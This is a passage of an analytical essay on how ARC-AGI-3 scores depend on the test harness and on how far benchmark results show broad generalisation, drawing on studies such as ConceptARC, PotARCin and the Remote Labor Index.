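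*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems. The system runs a compressed open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card for nine hours. In each game, the agent tries a short series of actions to test an idea about the rules. It then writes down which rules it has confirmed and which ideas it has ruled out, and saves any useful scripts. These files remain available when the model's working memory fills up. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard.

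Nobody trained this system's parameters on the test games, so it had to learn each game while playing. But Frieder designed it for ARC from the start, and one selected submission in each of the two competition tracks used a version of the model trained further by reinforcement learning. A high score shows that such a system can handle new games of this type. It is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a different type of task than the same score from a model that nobody had prepared for ARC.

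### OpenAI's case for keeping the model's reasoning

OpenAI looked into the harness because it found GPT-5.6 Sol's score puzzling. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored 7.8 per cent on simple-looking puzzle games. OpenAI's researchers read the records of play and found two problems with the model's memory.

GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the private reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model could no longer see its early experiments either.

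OpenAI then ran the model with its reasoning retained and with *compaction*, which replaces old messages with a summary. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its products, so on this view a test that removes them measures an agent that nobody uses.

OpenAI's score of 38.3 per cent comes from the public games, which are easier. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, which came from the semi-private games, so the comparison cannot show which model was better. OpenAI also reports only the combined effect of its two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the score.

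The human baseline also supports OpenAI's argument. People who played the games remembered what they had just been thinking, and nobody considered this an unfair aid. A model that loses its reasoning after each move is more like a person who has to rely on someone else's notes.

### The case for one common harness

ARC Prize wanted a minimal interface so that differences in scores would reflect differences between models. If every company chose its own set-up, a higher score might only mean that the company had better engineers. The foundation also argues that the standard harness leaves out nothing a player needs, because the model can write notes, and deciding what to keep is part of playing well. ARC Prize believes that a future AI system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness.

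The foundation was particularly worried about harnesses designed for its games, because these contain the designers' solutions. Its most extreme example is a program that replays human moves and scores 100 per cent on the public set. Schema, a less extreme harness described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. It scored 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

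That score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while they worked. Several other harnesses on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* have reached 99 or 100 per cent on the same games, one of them for $400. The models could therefore play these games with suitable help, but the results do not measure how much of that help would carry over to games the designers had not seen.

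The foundation tested this with harnesses that outside researchers had built around three public games. It then tried them on other public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another game, BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0 both with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

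Its own example only half supports this conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the researchers worked with, so the harness worked very well on one unseen game and not at all on another. The harness let the model use code to search the record of its past moves, which addresses the kind of memory problem that OpenAI later described. Alexis Fox, one of the Duke harness researchers, and her co-authors won the 2026 competition's prize for best paper with an approach of this kind.

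By the summer, OpenAI and Chollet disagreed less than headlines suggested. According to The Decoder, Chollet's reply to OpenAI rejected harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were available to all customers and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but found this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

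The common harness may also not have treated all models equally. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. The same harness can suit one company's models better than another's. ARC Prize now publishes and labels results for both set-ups, which seems the most useful solution for readers who check the labels.

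### What the gap between the scores can show

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra played the same games in all twelve runs, so the gap shows that it could work out nearly all of them and that the standard harness often prevented it from doing so. It also needed less computation with the adapter. On the games that both set-ups solved, at the same reasoning effort, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text that models process.

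Constantin emphasises that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. But with the standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points, and with the adapter, every score is so close to 100 per cent that more reasoning could hardly help. The comparison therefore does not show that reasoning matters less than memory in general.

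The bottom row also complicates the usual explanation of the gap. If the "none" setting really turns private reasoning off, the adapter has no private reasoning to preserve, yet it raised the score by more than 61 points. Most of that gain must then come from how the adapter handles the earlier conversation. Oddly, in the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

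The adapter consists of general features for managing memory, which OpenAI also offers for other kinds of work. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent is not evidence that it contained solutions to the games. The adapter differs in this respect from a harness like Schema, whose designers had ARC-AGI-3 in mind. Critics who treat the higher score as a trick and the lower one as the model's real ability overlook this difference.

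Both numbers measure a model together with its harness, since a model cannot play without one. The choice of harness can change the ranking. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2 to 70.3 per cent, but with their adapters GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead. The adapter scores are more useful for choosing a model for a product that keeps the model's reasoning. The standard scores better measure how well a model can keep track of a long task using only its own notes.

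The gap also does not show whether the games were as new to the models as the foundation intended. The format and 25 examples had been public for more than five months when Astra appeared, so any developer had time to generate similar games for training. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. If it did, Astra's score could have risen with both harnesses, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

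## Does a high score show broad generalisation?

Leading models using a provider adapter now score close to 100 per cent on games that Chollet's foundation designed to be unfamiliar. Researchers disagree about how much this proves. Some doubt that success on abstract puzzles and games predicts success at other tasks. Others, notably Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, find that models often reach the right answer using a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend. Researchers also disagree about whether two levels of generalisation are enough and whether tests should assume human knowledge.

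### Whether scores predict anything outside the test

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Psychologists often check this by testing whether scores predict another outcome, as a school might compare entrance exam results with later grades. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not established ARC's validity. He proposed large studies of human test-takers and, once AI systems could solve the puzzles, research into whether their scores matched their usefulness on real tasks. He had not measured the puzzles' generalisation difficulty either, so his claim that ARC tested broad generalisation was based on its design.

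Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports the criticism that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions whether ARC measures general fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. The paper points out that ARC's world of coloured grids has "idiosyncratic priors". In a reply to Gurevich, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked the more basic question of what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model of intelligence corresponds to.

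For a time, a high score on ARC-AGI-1 did not even predict a high score on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three between the two versions, whatever the method. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people too, but in the figures they cite, the average person's score fell only from 77 to 60 per cent. They concluded that AI systems had a fundamental weakness in combining rules. That conclusion now looks doubtful, because leading models passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 within months. Their scores may have risen partly because developers trained them on similar puzzles, in which case the rise is weak evidence of how well they would do on other tasks.

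A model can also improve greatly on ARC-AGI-3 while its average on other tests stays the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company, although Astra scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 when both used the same harness. The index combines many tests, so gains on some can cancel out losses on others. For example, Astra made up far fewer facts than its predecessor but did worse on a set of economically important tasks.

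ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", and their rules and goals are fixed, unlike those of most real situations.

### Near-perfect at games, 21 per cent at freelance work

Chollet's question can be tested on real tasks, such as paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives agents real freelance projects from many sectors. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 per cent for the model it describes, released in November 2026, and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

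Astra's 20.8 per cent does not contradict its near-perfect score on the games, because the two tests are hard for different reasons. An ARC-AGI-3 game has unfamiliar rules, but they are simple enough for some members of the public to work out in minutes, and the game shows when a level is complete. A freelance project may contain nothing unfamiliar, since a model's training data probably includes thousands of descriptions of how to design a product or edit a video, but the model still has to produce finished files that a client would accept.

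The standards also differ. ARC-AGI-3 compares an agent with the median person who completed each level, while the Remote Labor Index compares it with someone paid to do the job. ARC-AGI-3 also gives credit for each completed level, but a freelance project succeeds or fails as a whole. Suppose a project has 20 independent parts and one bad part spoils it. An agent that gets each part right 92.5 per cent of the time will succeed on only 21 per cent of such projects.

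The comparison shows that an ARC-AGI-3 score is a poor guide to how much work an agent can do. With their adapters, Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are about two points apart on the games, yet Fable 5.2 succeeds on twice as many freelance projects. Both game scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models well. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 is well ahead on the games too, but two models are too few to establish a correlation.

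A study of ARC-AGI-3's validity would have to compare many models of about the same age and check whether those that did unusually well on the games also did unusually well on work that was new to them. Showing that scores on both rose during 2026 would not be enough, because newer models are better at almost everything.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group asks whether a model that solves a puzzle has found the idea behind it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy ARC-style puzzles that each concern one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. They then compared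 the models' rules with those that people had written in an earlier study.

They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. The text version of the puzzles represents each colour with an arbitrary number. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. If a row contains the colours 2, 5 and 8 in that order, the intended rule and Claude's rule both return 5. If the order is 5, 2, 8, the correct answer is 2, but Claude's rule still returns 5.

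The table gives results in per cent for models that received the puzzles as text and could run code. The last column combines the other two.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Puzzles solved by the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 | up to 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 | up to 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 | up to 45 |
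| People | 73.0 | about 7 | 54 to 68 |

People did slightly worse than o3 when scored on grids alone, but probably did better when scored on intended rules. The size of their lead is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave with correct answers, often because the rule was missing or unclear. If all of these were unintended, people would be no better than o3. Judging the rules also took some interpretation, although four annotators who worked independently on a sample agreed about 85 per cent of the time.

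A model may not have used the rule it writes down, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined. Yet when each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same group every time for only slightly more than half of those puzzles. The percentages therefore show how often a model finds the intended idea and do not identify which puzzles it understands.

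When the models received pictures instead of text, their scores understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent. It often found the rule but got details of the grid wrong, such as its size.

The group also tested how much models depend on ARC's usual notation by replacing each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "&". GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers concluded that the model had overfitted to the digits. That is reasonable, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process. GPT-5.2 kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score after the change, so knowing the notation cannot explain all of it.

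It is debatable whether an unintended rule is a failure. Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect, and they accept that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to read the puzzles as numbers. They object to the claim that a high score proves humanlike abstraction. An unintended rule still generalises if it keeps working when the situation changes. ARC-AGI-3 is less open to this criticism than a puzzle with one test grid, because a player must apply what it has learned over at least six levels. A rule that works by coincidence on the first level is likely to fail on a later one.

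### Using the same rule in other ways

A person who understands a rule can usually do more than apply it once. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested this with five exercises on each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

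Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual format, but passed all five exercises on only 21 to 58 per cent. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score in the usual format, at 63.4 per cent, but passed all five exercises about as often as Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 24 percentage points higher in that format. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five exercises more than 8 per cent of the time.

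Much of the drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model that independently passed each exercise 90 per cent of the time would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every exercise. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different exercises, and in 20.2 per cent of trials with one exercise repeated five times. The small difference suggests that most failures came from ordinary unreliability rather than gaps in understanding that only a different exercise would reveal.

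The researchers also found that when a model had written a correct program but failed another exercise, its answer to that exercise agreed with its program only 21 per cent of the time. They present this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, so the low figure largely results from how agreement was measured. The result does show that writing a correct program did not guarantee correct answers on other exercises.

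The study has no human results for the five exercises. For the new puzzles, the researchers only checked that at least one colleague could produce the correct output in the ordinary way. Many people who understand an ARC puzzle could not write a Python program to solve it, so failing the programming exercise is weak evidence that a test-taker doesn't understand the rule.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a simpler check, testing each rule on more grids. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids for 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 per cent. Carelessness could explain only part of this gap. A solver that knew every rule but had a one-in-ten chance of slipping on each grid would get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time, but it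 would also get 90 per cent of all grids right. Qwen3.5-27B got only 63 per cent right, so it must often have had an incomplete rule or serious trouble applying the right one.

The same study found evidence that models do form some general ideas. Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's examples. They compared this with its activity for two other puzzles, one that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one that required a different operation. The activity was closer for the puzzle with the same operation up to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was still almost 72 per cent when all the puzzles compared looked alike. The model therefore represents something more abstract than the look of the grids, although the researchers have not shown that it uses this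 information to find its answers.

They also showed that extra examples can easily raise a score. A small network trained from scratch on the three examples of every puzzle got 18 per cent of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each puzzle, it got 77 per cent right, more than any of the large models had with three. This was local generalisation, because the network had practised every rule it was tested on, but a reader couldn't tell that from the score alone.

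### Five steps instead of two levels

If a model can apply a rule to one new grid but not to ten, or in one format but not another, a division into local and broad generalisation may hide too much. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how far learning carries from each training problem. Their "Generalization Spectrum" starts with 64 programming problems and removes one shared feature at each step:

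- **Exact recall:** the original problem, which the model answers in Python.
- **New language:** the same problem, answered in C++.
- **New story:** a problem with a different description, which the same program would solve.
- **Same category:** a different problem that needs a similar type of algorithm.
- **Same domain:** a recent programming problem with no deliberate connection to the original.

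A model may do better at every step just because it has memorised more. To control for this, the researchers compare versions of a model from points in training where they solve about the same share of the original problems. The table gives success rates in per cent for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In the last column, the model had no extra training, but its prompt included the matching original problem with its solution.

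| Step | Before training | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement learning | Solved example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 26 | 69 | 71 | 65 |
| New language | 24 | 44 | 63 | 57 |
| New story | 29 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Same category | 24 | 18 | 32 | 17 |
| Same domain | 22 | 20 | 34 | 10 |

The best method depends on how far the new problem is from the original. The solved example was by far the most useful when only the story changed, but it made the model worse than before on problems that needed a different program. The best argument for a graded scale is that a tester with only two levels would have to choose one of these distances as the "broad" test, and that choice would decide which method won.

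The errors also differed by step. C++ programs failed to compile 17.6 per cent of the time after imitation training and 5.5 per cent after reinforcement learning, so the imitation-trained model had partly learned the surface form of Python solutions. When the story changed, it more often chose the wrong kind of algorithm, apparently because it had learned to recognise the original wording. A single score for unfamiliar problems would combine these two weaknesses.

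The results for the last two steps are less certain. Each step has only 64 problems, so a difference of 8 points is about five problems. When the researchers trained on 256 problems, or used a second model, reinforcement learning kept its advantage on the nearer steps, but all methods did about equally well on the farthest two. The study therefore gives good evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better to close variants, but little evidence that it does so for distant ones.

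Adding more steps to the spectrum does not settle what counts as broad. Every step is a programming problem, and the spectrum's designers chose all four kinds of change in advance. Chollet's boundary between local and broad generalisation depends on whether the developers foresaw the situation, and distance alone does not measure that. A developer can prepare for a distant but predictable change, such as a new programming language, and fail to prepare for a small one that nobody expected. A tester could combine the two approaches by building several steps and keeping the tasks at each one secret from developers.

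### Grading agents by how much they can do

Other researchers, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in *Defining AI Agents*, grade agents by the range of tasks they have mastered. Aguilera Briones discusses Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which grades how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it covers. A system can therefore be superhuman at a narrow range of tasks or mediocre across a wide one. The scheme placed the leading language models of its time at the lowest level of general ability, "Emerging AGI".

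A breadth scale suits people who need to know what an agent can do now, such as employers or regulators. It avoids the difficult question of what the agent encountered in training, which makes it a different measure from Chollet's. An agent that had practised fifty household jobs would rank fairly high for breadth, but its rank would not show how well it could handle a fifty-first. An agent that knew only five jobs would rank lower, even if it could learn a sixth in an afternoon.

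Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence will not end such disagreements, because the definitions measure different things. He tests the claim that current systems have general intelligence because they outperform an educated adult on many mental tasks against several families of definition. Only the family based on performance supported the claim; the one based on learning new skills efficiently did not. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so the exercise is more an illustration than a proof. Still, it shows how two people can agree on every score an agent has received and disagree about how general it is.

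### Whether tests should assume human knowledge

Psychologists believe that people are born with the core knowledge that Chollet assumes in his tests, or acquire it soon after birth. Gurevich lists its main parts as knowledge of objects, agents that pursue goals, number and simple geometry. Chollet builds on this knowledge because no system learns without some assumptions, and none can do well on every conceivable problem. A system can therefore be general only over some range of tasks. He argues that the range that matters to us is the human one, and that a fair comparison between people and machines needs a test in which both start with similar knowledge.

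José Hernández-Orallo, a Spanish computer scientist, has argued that tests should measure abilities instead of performance on selected tasks. The scales would apply equally to people, animals and machines, without taking humans as the standard. His C-Test, whose problems have a calculated difficulty, was an early attempt. In principle, testers could use such scales to predict how an agent will do on new tasks. If a household agent can reliably plan only up to ten steps ahead, a tester can predict trouble with a job that needs fifteen without having tried that job. An ARC score does not allow such a prediction, because it does not show which abilities the solved puzzles required.

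Leaving humans out of the measure is a real advantage for anyone worried about validity, but somebody still has to decide which abilities to measure. A calculated difficulty also depends on the programming language that the designer takes as the reference, the same weakness that Gurevich found in Chollet's formula. Chollet's approach has the practical benefit that anyone can check it by giving the test to people.

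People and models start an ARC puzzle with different knowledge, even though the puzzles are limited to core knowledge and exclude subjects such as history and chemistry. People see a picture and recognise objects at once. A model usually receives rows of digits, and o3's score on ConceptARC fell by more than half when it received pictures instead. Models may also have been trained on many ARC puzzles, whereas most people have seen few or none. Comparing a model's ARC score with a person's is therefore weaker evidence of how well each learns than Chollet intended.

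Human priors matter more when the aim is to work with people. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar patterns can be valuable in science, such as in the study of proteins. But someone who tells a household robot to clear "the things on the top shelf" needs it to interpret "things" and "top" as they do. A robot that had learned to remove whatever was smallest might choose correctly for weeks and then throw away the wrong object.

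### Testing useful work, whether or not it is new

The Remote Labor Index takes a third approach and ignores novelty. A client who needs a product design does not care whether the agent worked it out or had practised many similar ones. On this view, memorised skill is a problem only if it fails, and a large enough sample of real jobs will include cases where it does. The approach also avoids arguments about priors, because only the client's standard matters.

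Chollet's objection to skill-based tests still applies. If developers train an agent on the kinds of project in the index, its score will rise, but the agent may not improve at other kinds of work. This matters little where the work stays the same. But a business whose tools and requests change every month needs to know how well the agent will handle the next change, and a score on last year's projects is weak evidence of that.

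Tests of useful work do not always rank models in the same order. Anthropic's table includes two tests of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by 45.5 to 42.8 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, but Astra wins by 65.5 to 62.3 per cent on FrontierSWE v2. The differences are small and may partly be chance, but if two coding tests can rank the models differently, neither is a reliable guide to how well the models would do at architecture or video editing. An employer who wants to know how well an agent will do a particular kind of work will learn most by testing it on that work, with tasks its developers have not seen.
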